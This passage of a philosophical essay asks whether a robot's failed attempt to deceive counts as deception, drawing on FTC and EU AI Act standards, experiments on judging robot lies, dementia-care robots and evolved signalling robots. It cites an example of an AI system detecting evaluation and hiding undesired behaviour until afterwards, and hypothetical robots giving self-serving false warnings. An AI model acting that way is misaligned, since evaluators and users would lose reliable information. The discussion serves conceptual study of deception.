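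The most direct reason to count a failed attempt as deception is that the agent's conduct is the same whether or not it succeeds. Two robots with the same software and records might park across the south doors of two identical buildings. One visitor looks up and draws the wrong conclusion, while the other is looking at his phone and doesn't notice. Nobody could tell from the robots' plans or movements which of them had succeeded. If "deception" describes what a robot did, it seems strange to apply it to only one of them.

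Requiring success also makes deception depend on luck. If a night porter has moved the parcel without updating the records, the robot's trick gives the visitor a true belief. It would be odd if the porter's action made the robot's behaviour any more honest. Shiffrin remarks that a listener's gullibility can't determine whether someone lied, and it seems that it shouldn't determine whether a robot engaged in deception either.

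A failed attempt also gives people reason to distrust the robot. A visitor who sees through the trick learns that the robot will try to mislead him and has good reason to doubt whatever it does next, while a visitor who believed it doesn't know this yet. Someone trying to predict the robot's behaviour would learn much the same from a failed attempt as from a successful one, and may learn about the failed one sooner.

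The usual reply is that the term "attempted deception" already covers this, since both robots attempted to deceive and one of them did. For Ryle, an achievement is the fact that the work had a certain result, not a further act, and he accepts that the result may be due to luck. So on the success view, luck determines the result of the robot's action without changing the action itself. Similarly, a runner who loses to a faster rival may have run just as well as one who wins. We can blame both robots' designers equally and trust both robots equally little. We can also still use "deceived" to say that one of the visitors now has a false belief, which somebody ought to correct. If the word applied to both visitors, we would need another way to say this.

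The reply seems right about the verb "deceive" but less decisive about the noun "deception". Simpson applies the noun to attempts, and "The guards caught him practising deception" doesn't clearly imply that he fooled anyone. Researchers who count attempts as deception are therefore not misusing the word, but they need to say that they do so. Otherwise, a report of fifty deceptions could mean that fifty people formed false beliefs or that fifty attempts fooled nobody.

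Hopeless attempts are also a problem for the attempt view. Suppose a robot with a very poor model of human vision covers its own camera when the visitor arrives, assuming that he can't see a robot that can't see him. It is trying to make him believe that nobody is there, so on the attempt view this is as much deception as a carefully planned false trail. One can accept that, but it puts a harmless muddle in the same category as a trick that would fool nearly everyone.

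### Likely to mislead

A third answer is that behaviour counts as deceptive if it tends to mislead people, even if it misled nobody on this occasion. This separates the robot that covers its camera from the one that lays a convincing trail. Ryle gives a partly similar account of abilities, on which saying that a person *can* do a certain sort of thing, such as solve anagrams, means that he can be relied on to succeed reasonably often, even without luck. A single failed trick or lucky success therefore doesn't show whether a robot is able to deceive people.

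In American consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies a standard of this kind when it enforces a statute against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC, 1983), the test is whether a practice is likely to mislead, "rather than whether it causes actual deceptions". The practice may be a claim, an omission or other conduct connected with a sale. The statement quotes a court's concern about "crafty advertisers" who convey deceptive messages by means other than spoken words.

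A customer might ask a shop's robot assistant for a kettle when there are hundreds in the storeroom. Without speaking, the robot goes in, stays there for several minutes and slowly comes out with one kettle, as though it had found the last. Under the FTC's standard, this could be deceptive even if this particular customer didn't notice the delay or saw the full shelves through the door.

The standard still requires a representation, omission or practice, so a robot that broke down on its way to the storeroom would not meet it. It must also be likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably. In a 1963 decision that it later quoted, the FTC said that the name "Danish pastry" is not deceptive just because a few people may think all of it comes from Denmark. But misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers can be enough. When a seller aims at a particular group, such as children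 or people who are terminally ill, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would react.

The tendency to mislead may also need evidence. The FTC dismissed a complaint that customers would mistake unmarked souvenirs in Alaska for the handmade work of Alaska Natives, because nobody had shown that customers assumed this. For the robot with the kettles, one would want to know how many customers take a long wait to mean that stock is low.

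Finally, the practice must be material, meaning likely to affect what people choose or do about a product. If nobody cared whether the kettle was the last one, the robot's performance would not violate the rule, however many people believed it. D1 has no such condition, so a robot that makes someone believe a trivial falsehood about a kettle has deceived them under D1.

A seller's intention isn't one of these elements, but it can help to establish them. The FTC presumes that an interpretation of a claim is reasonable if the seller intended it. It also infers that an implied claim is material if there is evidence that the seller meant to make it. This makes sense because a seller who tries to create an impression probably expects it to influence buyers. An attempt to deceive can therefore be evidence that a claim tends to mislead.

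Suppose an advertiser makes up a claim about a product and it happens to be true. The FTC says that advertising without a reasonable basis is deceptive, because most advertisements that make objective claims imply that the advertiser has grounds for them. A customer who believes the claim would be right about the product but mistaken in thinking that the advertiser had grounds for it. Similarly, Ibbieta's guards were right about where Gris was but mistaken in thinking that Ibbieta was being sincere.

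A seller who uses deception to get a first meeting with a buyer may also violate the law, even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

A further question is how strong the tendency to mislead must be. According to the textbook chapter *Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission*, a "capacity to deceive" was enough before 1983, and critics complained that the newer wording, "likely to mislead", would be harder to prove. Almost any behaviour could mislead someone, so the older wording, read literally, would rule out very little.

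Outside the law, the main difficulty with the tendency view is that a tendency to mislead depends on the audience as well as the behaviour. The exaggerated path, for example, lost much of its effect once people had seen it a few times, and people who had been warned about deceptive robots misread some honest routes. If behaviour were deceptive whenever it misled people often enough, those honest routes could count as deceptive for that audience. Many people would accept calling the routes "deceptive", since we call appearances and distances deceptive without blaming anyone. But it is less natural to say that a robot engaged in deception by driving straight to its destination.

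### The objective or the effect

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive methods "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. This part of the wording combines the attempt view, based on the objective, with the success view, based on the effect, and doesn't mention likelihood.

The Act doesn't define "deceptive techniques", but the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* say they involve presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their free choice. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published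 the draft on 4 February 2025, two days after the prohibitions took effect.

No person has to intend the deception. The European Commission notes that a system may learn deceptive techniques simply because they improve its performance at its task. Accounts based on function are attempts to answer whose objective the deception would then be.

Deceptive techniques alone don't make a system illegal. The Commission lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

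1. Somebody places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. This distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and result in a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
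4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Likelihood appears only in the fourth condition, where it applies to the harm. The third is hard to apply to failed attempts, because an objective is enough under its opening words, but it then refers to a decision that results from the distortion. The Article has the same structure, with the words about objective and effect followed by "thereby causing them to take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". Someone could argue from the word "objective" that the prohibition covers a system that tries to distort people's choices and fails. An opponent could point to "causing" and reply that a person who ignored the system made no such decision. The European Commission says that the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly, because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or, for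 companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. This seems to favour the second reading.

The robot with the kettles would probably fall outside the European rule on either reading, because buying a kettle in a hurry is hardly significant harm. The FTC treats harm as likely whenever people would have chosen differently without the deception, whereas the European rule requires significant harm as a separate condition. Unlike D1, both standards concern what people decide. A visitor who believed the robot at the south door and then went home would be deceived under D1, but going home would be the kind of decision the European rule describes only if the false belief caused it.

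One of the Commission's examples of a deceptive technique does not require a false statement. An AI system learns to recognise when somebody is evaluating it, stops its undesired behaviour during the evaluation, and resumes it afterwards. If the evaluators believe what they see and approve the system, they have made a decision they would not otherwise have made. If they notice the pattern and reject the system, it has still used the technique, and on the attempt view it has still engaged in deception. But it has not deceived the evaluators or led them to the wrong decision.

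## How people judge a robot whose deception fails

Philosophers and regulators can choose whether to define deception to include failed attempts, but only asking people shows how they ordinarily use the word. Kneer asked them about a robot that speaks. In half of the versions of his hotel story, Ken's attempt to mislead the guest fails because the manager really has gone out.

### The accidental truth

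Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 333. He left out anyone who failed an attention check or a comprehension question, answered in under ten seconds, or was not a native English speaker. Each participant read one version of the story and answered yes or no to each of the three questions.

| Share answering yes | Human, claim false | Robot, claim false | Human, claim true | Robot, claim true |
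|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ken lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Ken intended to deceive the guest | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| Ken actually deceived the guest | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

(The percentages in the last two rows follow from the regression tables in the paper, which shows them only in a chart.)

People answered similarly about the robot (64%) and the human (75%), and the difference is not statistically significant (p = .125). In a preprint, Kneer had called it "just about significant" (p = .038), but that test treated the human's 75% as exact, although it came from only about 70 readers. The published test allows for chance in both groups. With groups this small, the true gap could be anything from zero to about 25 points, so the result doesn't establish that people judge the robot and the human alike.

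One difference between the agents was significant. When the claim was accidentally true, 97% of participants thought the human had intended to deceive, while 78% thought the robot had. Kneer suggests this explains why slightly fewer people said the robot had lied.

Participants also rated how much blame Ken deserved, from 1 (none at all) to 7 (a lot). They blamed the robot about as much as the human (F(1,329) = 0.277, p = .599). They blamed Ken less if his claim happened to be true (F(1,329) = 16.52, p < .001), and this difference was about the same for both agents (p = .916). Kneer gives the average ratings only in a chart, but the test statistics imply that the truth of the claim accounted for about 5% of the variation in blame. It had a far larger effect on whether people said Ken had deceived the guest.

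The exclusions could have affected these results. Kneer had assigned people at random, but 190 participants were left in the versions with a false claim and only 143 in those with a true one. Many readers of the true versions probably failed the comprehension question, which asked whether Ken's statement was true or false. Some may have missed the twist at the end, and others may have answered from Ken's point of view. If about 200 people started in the true versions, roughly 57 were excluded. Even if all of them had said that Ken deceived the guest, only about 40% of the full group would have said so, still a minority.

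### Three judgements

The natural interpretation is that people distinguish lying, intending to deceive and deceiving, and think that only deceiving has to succeed. The same participants answered all three questions, so at least 59% of those who read about a human telling an accidental truth must have said that he lied but did not deceive the guest. For the robot, the minimum is 46%. This fits the traditional definitions of lying and deceiving.

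Luck still had some effect on whether people said that Ken lied, however. The share who said so fell from 92% to 75% for the human and 64% for the robot. Research on human speakers has found a similar pattern. In *Prototype Semantics* (1981), the linguists Coleman and Kay proposed that a typical lie has three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. According to their summary, quoted by hellog (2016), a blog on the history of English, they wrote stories for all eight combinations of these features and asked people how far the character had lied. The story with all three features scored highest and the one with none scored lowest. The speaker's belief that the statement was false mattered most, and whether it was in fact false mattered least.

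In one of their stories, Katerina hasn't studied for an arithmetic test, so she tells her mother she is sick. To her surprise, she really is, and she develops measles later that day. Roughly seven in ten participants said she had lied, close to Kneer's figure for the human receptionist.

In *The Truth about Lying*, Turri and Turri criticise Coleman and Kay's older study because its stories differed in more than the three features and its participants knew what it was about. Kneer's versions avoid the first problem because they differ only in the description of Ken and in where the manager is at the end. Coleman and Kay also asked only about lying, so their study can't show whether people would have said that Katerina deceived her mother.

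*Lying, Fast and Slow*, by Turri and Turri, describes a later experiment in which 125 people had to think for at least thirty seconds before judging whether a dishonest speaker had lied. When the statement was false, 94% said yes, compared with 58% when it was accidentally true. Turri and Turri think the best explanation may be that lies are typically false but don't have to be, just as birds typically fly but penguins don't. An accidentally true statement would then be an atypical lie, which would explain why most people, but not all, call it a lie.

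Kneer also concludes that the intention to deceive is what matters for lying. His experiment can't show this, because Ken has the same intention in every version. Gaszczyk and Krogulska (2024) provide better evidence in *Lying by explaining*. They compared false explanations that differed only in whether the speaker meant to deceive, and found that people distinguished between them. Some of Kneer's participants seem to have thought Ken lied without intending to deceive. When the claim was false, 92% said he lied, but only about 84% said he intended to deceive. Those who said only that he lied may have thought he just wanted the guest to leave the manager alone and didn't care what the guest believed.

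### What the guest gets wrong

In the lucky versions, a guest who trusts Ken is right about the manager but, like Ibbieta's guards, wrongly assumes that the speaker is sincere. By the traditional definition, if Ken meant to mislead the guest about what Ken believes, he has deceived him. But more than four in five participants said that Ken had not deceived the guest.

Participants may have taken the question to be about the manager, since that was what the guest had asked about. Or they may count a false belief as deception only if producing it was the deceiver's goal. Ken wanted to keep the guest away from the manager, and misleading the guest about Ken's own opinion was at most a means to that. Asking "Did Ken deceive the guest about what Ken believed?" would help to decide between these explanations. If most people said yes, they would agree with the traditional definition, and the low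 figures would only reflect which belief they had in mind.

A bigger problem with treating these answers as evidence that deception must succeed is that the story ends when Ken has spoken, so readers never learn whether the guest believed him. Nearly everyone still said that Ken had actually deceived the guest when the claim was false. Presumably they assumed that a hotel guest would believe the receptionist. But someone who thinks that telling a deliberate falsehood counts as deceiving even if nobody believes it would have given the same answers.

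Kneer's results therefore show that most people won't say "deceived" if the claim turns out to be true. They don't show that people also require the target to believe the claim, because the hotel scenario includes no case like that of the visitor who sees the robot across the south door, realises it is a trick and walks north.

### The wording of the questions

The questions may have encouraged people to distinguish intending to deceive from deceiving. Participants had to say whether Ken intended to deceive the guest and then whether he "actually" did. Anyone who reads both questions is likely to assume that the answers can differ, and the twist at the end of the story suggests how.

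Wording had a large effect in similar experiments on lying. Turri and Turri wrote a story in which federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. He thinks she is at her brother's house, so he says she is at the grocery store, and she actually is there. When asked yes/no questions, 78% of participants judged that Jacob had lied or had not told the truth. In another experiment, participants were given four descriptions of what he had done, and 88% chose "He tried to tell a lie but failed to tell a lie". Turri and Turri concluded that a lie has to be false, and that people had answered the yes/no questions from Jacob's perspective or used them to express disapproval.

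Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann, in *Lying despite telling the truth*, replied that the new options had changed the question. People don't normally distinguish between trying to lie and lying, so readers may have thought they were being asked whether Jacob's statement was true. When the options made clear that it had turned out to be true, 72% chose the one in which he had succeeded in telling a lie. In another experiment, a man made a promise he later couldn't keep. Although he had obviously made the promise, most people chose the option that he had "tried but failed" to make one, seemingly to describe how things turned out.

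The word "actually" could have had the same effect in the hotel story. A participant who answered no may have meant only that the guest got correct information. This is less worrying for "deceive" than for "lie", because we have independent reason to think that "deceive" requires a result. Still, researchers could easily check this by asking each participant only one of the three questions and leaving out "actually".

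Kneer called for replications with other stories, pictures of different robots, and physical robots in a laboratory. Later experiments, such as those with the card-game adviser and the ice cream robot, did not compare successful deception with failed deception. Most of the evidence on how people judge a robot's failed deception therefore comes from the 74 people who read that the robot Ken had told the truth by accident.

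### When the robot does not speak

None of the experiments on silent robots discussed so far tested whether people would say a robot had deceived someone it failed to fool, though some must have included participants who were not fooled. Some viewers correctly guessed where Dragan and colleagues' moving disc was heading, for example, but their task was to name its goal, not to judge the disc. *Deceptive actions to improve the attribution of rationality to playing robotic agents* comes closer, since many players presumably saw through at least one of the robot's feints. But they said only whether it had feinted, so their answers are little evidence of how people use the word "deceive".

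In other studies, such as *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, participants rated how deceptive a robot's behaviour was, whereas Kneer asked whether the robot had deceived. Someone could rate a clumsy trick as highly deceptive and still deny that it deceived anyone. Readers comparing the two kinds of study may therefore see a disagreement about robots when the only difference is whether the question used "deceptive" or "deceive".

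Kneer's result may not carry over to silent robots, even though people's reluctance to say that Ken deceived the guest doesn't seem to depend on his having spoken. Kneer's participants could condemn Ken by saying that he had lied, without saying that he had deceived anybody. "Lie" doesn't fit a robot that parks across the wrong door, at least on the traditional definition, so people who want to call its behaviour dishonest might stretch "deceive" to cover the failed attempt. More than 18% might then say that the robot deceived someone.

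The other reason is that Kneer told his readers what Ken was thinking. Someone watching a real robot has to work out what it is trying to do, which some players in the bottle game failed to do. This would be even harder if the deception failed by accident. If a porter had already moved the parcel into the south room, a robot that parked there as a decoy would seem to be guarding it honestly.

A better experiment would vary the visitor's belief and the parcel's location separately. In one version, the visitor wrongly concludes that the parcel is in the south room. In another, he sees through the trick. In a third, he concludes that the parcel is in the south room and is right, because the porter has moved it there. The robot would speak in half of the stories and park across the door in the other half, and each reader would answer only whether it deceived the visitor. If people require a false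 belief about the parcel's location, they should say yes only to the first version. If false evidence is enough, they should also say yes to the second, and if an attempt is enough, they should say yes to all three. The hotel story can't separate the first two standards, because its readers never learn what the guest believed.

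## Deception without intention: effect and function

Most verdicts so far on the robot at the wrong door depend on what it was trying to do. A sceptic can object that a robot never tries to do anything, since it is only motors, sensors and a program. On that view, a robot that says nothing and fools nobody hasn't even attempted to deceive anyone.

One can answer the sceptic by looking for the intention in the people who built the robot, by judging the behaviour by its effect on the visitor, or by asking why the robot came to behave that way. None of these answers requires deception to involve a statement, but they differ on whether behaviour that misleads no one can still be deceptive.

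### The engineer as the deceiver

In Kant's example of the packed bag, the owner deceives the thief, not the bag. Esposito and colleagues regard a robot as an instrument of deception and put its developers in the owner's place. The traditional definitions then apply to the engineer, who has tried and failed to deceive if the visitor sees through the trick. They apply even if the engineer is asleep at the time and has never heard of this visitor, just as a forger can deceive a shopkeeper he will never meet.

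Robots that learn are harder to fit into this account. Suppose nobody told the robot to park across the south door. Its engineers gave it a point for each day no stranger found the parcel, and it tried different parking places until one worked. The engineers wanted the parcel to stay hidden but never thought about what visitors would believe. Nobody intended to mislead the visitor, so on this account nobody deceived him. Yet it would be odd to call this an accident, since the robot parks there every day because of what earlier visitors concluded.

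Esposito and colleagues say that robots often deceive unintentionally. This is hard to reconcile with their view that the robot is just an instrument, because an instrument of deception needs somebody who uses it to deceive.

Their view is stronger as a claim about responsibility. A company may be responsible for the false beliefs its robot causes even if nobody there intended them, much as an owner may be responsible for a dog's bite. But deciding who is responsible for a false belief does not settle whether the behaviour that caused it was deception.

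### Deception by appearance

Another answer starts from the person who has the false belief. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to Sharkey and Sharkey, who write about robot ethics. They hold that creating the illusion that a robot has a mind is deceptive, and that people can form false beliefs about robots without anyone intending it. On this view, a robot seal with big eyes and soft fur could deceive someone just by lying in their lap.

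On this view, deception requires success. If she never takes the seal for a living thing, no deception has occurred, and because intention doesn't matter, there was no failed attempt either. One could instead call the seal deceptive because it is likely to mislead people, which is the standard American consumer law applies to advertisements, but that would describe the seal's tendency rather than its effect on her.

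People disagree about how mistaken someone must be about a robot to count as deceived. According to Wang and colleagues, Sorell and Draper call it deception only if the robot's design makes someone believe that it is a real human or animal. Esposito and colleagues report that Sætra calls this full deception, but also recognises partial deception, in which someone knows that the robot is a machine but subconsciously reacts to it as if it were real. He compares this to the way a poster with eyes can reduce antisocial behaviour.

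But if partial deception is deception, the poster deceives people who know that it is a poster. These people believe nothing false, unless a reflex counts as a belief. Sorell and Draper avoid this problem, but their test seems too strict, because someone who knows that the seal is a machine but thinks it loves her is also wrong about something important.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 studies in which 558 people with dementia met a total of 21 different robots, most of them shaped like animals. Designers gave some of the robots signs of life. A small humanoid called Nao swayed slightly when it wasn't talking, as though breathing, and some robot pets had a simulated heartbeat.

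Some people seemed to take the robots for living things. One woman with severe dementia tried to undress a crying baby robot called Hiro, apparently to check its diaper. Another participant said, "I can't breastfeed him."

However, caring for a robot doesn't prove that someone has a false belief about it. One person told the robot seal Paro that they loved it, but also remarked, while scratching its tummy, "There are his batteries." Someone else felt sorry for a robot cat with "two broken legs" but added, "Good job it's not real!" As Wang and colleagues note, people without dementia also talk to robots as if the robots had feelings, and many do so knowingly.

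To separate these cases, they use dual-process theory, a psychological theory that distinguishes fast, automatic judgements from slow, deliberate ones. On their proposal, a person who forms a quick impression that the robot is alive and never corrects it by reflection may be deceived, but a person who chooses to play along is not. One participant took a robot cat for a real cat on some days and recognised it as a robot on others. This person was presumably deceived only some of the time, even if the cat always behaved the same way, so nobody could tell from the cat alone whether it deceives people.

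The studies also don't show that the robots' appearance caused any deception. The staff who brought in Hiro treated it like a human baby, and one of them asked a participant to look after "this baby". Anyone who took Hiro for a real baby may have relied more on the staff's words than on the robot's looks. Only seven of the 26 studies described how staff introduced the robot, and most of the evidence about what people believed came from carers and researchers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the studies can't establish which features lead to deception.

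Designers often make robots look human without thinking of it as misleading anyone. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, define deception as "a deliberate act", yet they also count humanlike design as deception when the designer didn't intend it. These two statements conflict. But their framework depends on neither, because it sorts systems by what they claim about themselves:

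- Level 0: the system claims nothing humanlike, as with an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner.
- Level 1: it has humanlike features but makes clear that it is a machine.
- Level 2: it also presents itself as having aims of its own.
- Level 3: it claims emotions or a lasting self.

The owner of a vacuum cleaner may name it and even believe that it has moods, but the vacuum cleaner stays at Level 0. If any false belief about a machine were enough for deception, the vacuum cleaner would have deceived its owner. People form false beliefs about machines for many reasons, and those beliefs alone do not show whether someone was deceived or merely mistaken.

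### Fireflies and false alarms

Biologists also have to distinguish deception from simple mistakes among creatures that probably have no intentions. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the flashes of females of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come to mate. Artiga and Paternotte (2017) point out in *Deception* that a firefly surely has no complex intentions, but that the males haven't simply made a mistake.

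The usual solution is to look at who benefits. Searcy and Nowicki, whom Artiga and Paternotte quote, require the receiver of a deceptive signal to respond in a way that benefits the sender. The philosopher Brian Skyrms has a similar account, which *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) breaks down into three conditions: one animal conveys misinformation to another, this happens systematically, and it benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. "Systematically" means that the misinformation forms a pattern and is not just a single instance.

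Low-ranking capuchin monkeys sometimes give an alarm call when there is no predator, which distracts the dominant monkeys and gives the callers a better chance at the food. A capuchin that calls because it wrongly thinks it has seen a predator also misinforms the others. Skyrms can count the first callers as deceivers because their calls belong to a pattern that benefits them, while the second monkey has just made a mistake.

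Skyrms measures the information that a signal $m$ carries about a state of the world $q$ by how much the signal changes the probability of that state:

$$I(m,q) = \log_2 \frac{P(q \mid m)}{P(q)}$$

The result is zero if the signal leaves the state's probability unchanged, positive if the signal raises it, and negative if the signal lowers it. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of a state that isn't actual.

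### A lamp that lights too often

Suppose a robot and a technician share a workshop where gas leaks in 10% of rounds. Only the robot can detect the gas, and it has a lamp to warn the technician. The robot lights the lamp whenever there is a leak, but also in 5% of the safe rounds, because it gets the workbench to itself when the technician retreats.

Of 1,000 rounds, 100 will have a leak and 900 will be safe. The lamp will light in all 100 rounds with a leak and in 45 of the safe ones, or 145 times in total. When the technician sees it lit, the probability of a leak is therefore 100/145, or about 69%, up from 10% before he looked.

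In any of the 45 safe rounds with a lit lamp, the signal carries about +2.8 bits of information about a leak that isn't there and about −1.5 bits about the actual state, which is safe. The lamp misinforms the technician because it raises the probability of a leak and lowers the probability of the actual state.

Suppose that he knows how often the lamp lights falsely and retreats if the probability of a leak is above 50%.

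| Share of safe rounds in which the lamp lights | False warnings in 1,000 rounds | Probability of a leak when the lamp is lit | What the technician does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | Retreats |
| 5% | 45 | 69% | Retreats |
| 11% | 99 | 50.3% | Retreats |
| 20% | 180 | 36% | Stays |

The robot gains most at about 11%, where there is nearly one false warning for every true one. The trick works only while a lit lamp is more likely than not to indicate a real leak. If the robot gives many more false warnings than that, the technician ignores the lamp altogether, even when there is a leak.

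Whether the lamp still deceives him at 20% depends on what counts as success. In safe rounds, the lit lamp raises the probability of a leak from 10% to 36%, so it still misinforms him in Skyrms's sense. But he correctly thinks there probably isn't a leak, so he lacks the false belief that the traditional definition requires. He also stays at the bench, so the robot no longer gains anything. If it always lit the lamp this often, Skyrms's requirement of a benefit would not be met either.

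Suppose instead that a single warning fails. The robot keeps to 5% and the technician usually retreats, but today he has his back to the lamp and carries on working. False warnings of this type still benefit the robot in general, even though this one achieved nothing. In the version of Skyrms's account that Artiga and Paternotte set out, the conditions about benefit and harm apply to types of signal, so the type has to succeed often enough to benefit the robot, but not every time. Whether the lamp carries misinformation depends on how often it lights with and without a leak, not on whether the technician turned round. Today's warning therefore seems to count as deceptive, although it deceived nobody in the ordinary sense.

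The table assumes that the technician knows the current rate. If the robot's rate rose from 5% to 20% overnight, he would probably go on treating a lit lamp as 69% likely to be a true warning until he learned otherwise from experience. In the meantime, the robot would get the bench through false warnings four times as often as before.

Misinformation alone is not enough for deception. Artiga and Paternotte discuss an objection by McWhirter about half-truths, which can be adapted to the workshop. Suppose every robot in the building honestly lights the same lamp for a gas leak or a reversing forklift, and everybody knows this. When there is a leak, the lamp also raises the probability that a forklift is reversing. By Skyrms's measure the lamp carries misinformation, but nobody is using it to trick anyone. McWhirter therefore requires the sender to misuse the signal, by using it differently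 from the average member of the population.

Requiring a benefit as well may not be enough either. Suppose the robot is honest, but a faulty sensor detects gas in 5% of the safe rounds. All the numbers stay the same, and the robot still gets the bench 45 times because of false warnings. It benefits systematically from a mere fault, and the technician loses out. A biologist might reply that benefits matter because natural selection preserves whatever produces them. But nothing preserves the fault in this robot, which would have the same sensor even if the technician never retreated. It differs from the deceptive robot in why it gives false warnings.

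### Behaviour that exists because it misleads

Artiga and Paternotte build their definition on such reasons. The function of a trait, as they use the word, is the effect that explains why the trait exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so only pumping is the function. They call a state deceptive if two conditions hold:

1. It has the function of causing misinformation, or of keeping somebody from acquiring a piece of information.
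2. It actually leads to misinformation.

They include condition 2 because they treat "deceive" as a success verb, so an unsuccessful attempt meets only condition 1.

This gives the sceptic an answer. The robot that learned to protect the parcel now parks across the south door because earlier visitors who saw it there drew the wrong conclusion. If today's visitor walks north, the behaviour has failed to perform its function, as a heart does when it stops pumping. We can call this a failed attempt to deceive without supposing that the robot wanted anything. A robot whose battery ran out at the same door has made no such attempt. The two may look identical from the corridor, but an engineer could tell them apart from the training records.

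The faulty sensor doesn't count as deceptive, because its errors don't exist to mislead. The capuchin's honest mistake doesn't count either. Capuchins have alarm calls because the calls carried real information about predators often enough.

Artiga and Paternotte also drop the requirement that the deceiver benefit. People tell white lies that help the listener and leave themselves worse off, and a robot that tells Maria her dead husband is still alive may gain nothing from it. Artiga and Paternotte could not find a real case in nature where deception helped the target or harmed the deceiver, so they made some up. In one, monkeys that spot an elusive predator use the alarm call for a different one. The others flee in a way that isn't ideal but is better than staying, and the caller makes itself easier to catch. One could reply that the call has come to mean either predator, so the caller deceives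 nobody. Artiga and Paternotte think this is less plausible because the monkeys' way of fleeing doesn't suit the elusive predator. The human white lie seems to be the stronger argument.

The function account also allows for deception without any signal. Biologists often use "signal" for something that evolved because of its effect on others and works because their response to it also evolved. The Australian sea dragon resembles seaweed, and some passionflowers have structures that resemble butterfly eggs and keep butterflies from laying there. Neither the sea dragon's predators nor the butterflies evolved to respond to the imitation as such, so Artiga and Paternotte deny that these are signals. But both resemblances exist because they mislead. If Artiga and Paternotte are right, deception requires neither a statement nor a signal, and a robot painted the colour of the floor could deceive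 people too. *Deception as Mimicry* later extended this theory and argued that signalling games, though useful, had encouraged people to focus too narrowly on deceptive signals.

The philosopher Vladimir Krstić first planned to explain deception as a kind of manipulation. In the preface to *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), he credits Artiga and Paternotte, along with Fallis, with changing his mind. Some papers on AI systems, including *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), also adopt functional definitions, because these definitions don't require finding an intention in the system.

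### Robots that evolved to mislead

An experiment with very simple robots shows how misleading signals can arise without anyone planning them. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena three metres square. A food source and a poison source in the arena both gave off red light, and the robots could tell them apart only from close up. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Each robot could also light a blue ring that the others could see.

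The robots' scores did not depend directly on how they used their lights, but attracting others to the food could put a robot at a disadvantage because only eight of the ten could feed at once.

A network of 30 connections controlled each robot, and 30 artificial genes, initially random, set the strengths of those connections. In one version of the experiment, the researchers bred each new generation from the 200 highest-scoring robots out of 1,000 and mixed the offspring so that each colony contained unrelated robots. They ran this for 500 generations and repeated it 20 times.

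In all 20 runs, these robots came to light up mostly when they were far from the food. In 17 of the runs, robots still tended to approach blue light. The colonies did significantly worse than colonies whose lights had been disabled.

By contrast, when each colony consisted of ten genetically identical robots and the researchers selected whole colonies, colonies with lights did better than those without. The robots signalled mainly near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in the other eight. They had the same bodies and the same kind of network as before, so the difference came from how they were related and selected. Real robots with the evolved controllers behaved as the simulated ones had.

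Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots kept approaching a light that often misled them because it had been useful at first. The early robots lit up at random, but they gathered around the food, so there was more blue light there and approaching it helped robots find the food. Once robots were attracted to blue light, one that lit up elsewhere could draw competitors away from the food. The attraction weakened significantly over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if robots were gradually evolving not to follow an unreliable signal, much as the technician stops responding to the lamp.

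Nobody programmed these robots to mislead, and it is far-fetched to think that a network of 30 connections intends to. If only designers can deceive, there was no deception here. If deception requires false beliefs, we must decide whether anything in such a network counts as a belief. On the function account, lighting up far from the food is deceptive if the behavior spread because it misled other robots, and a robot that did so without attracting any others made a failed attempt at deception.

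The evidence that the lights spread because they helped the robots that used them is fairly good but indirect. The pattern appeared in every run, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the drop in colony scores shows only that the lights hurt the group. A direct test would be to disable the light in some members of a colony and see whether they got less food than the others.

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied how robots evolve to withhold information. Their robots searched for food and could produce blue light, which they did at random at first. According to Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, after about 500 generations, about 60% of the robots never lit up near the food, while about 10% lit up there most of the time. A third were strongly attracted to the light and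 another third avoided it.

A robot that keeps its light off near food, like the one that locks both storerooms, may leave others ignorant without giving them a false belief. Artiga and Paternotte's condition 1 covers withholding information, so keeping the light off can have a deceptive function if robots evolved to do it because it kept competitors away. If a robot's light had never worked, its darkness would have no such function.

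### Accidents and first times

Because a function depends on history, the function account can have surprising implications for new behaviour. Artiga and Paternotte imagine a mutation that suddenly makes part of a population misuse an existing signal. On McWhirter's view, this could be deception straight away if the misuse benefits the senders and harms the receivers. Artiga and Paternotte think it is more like a collective error, since misleading receivers is not yet the reason the signal exists.

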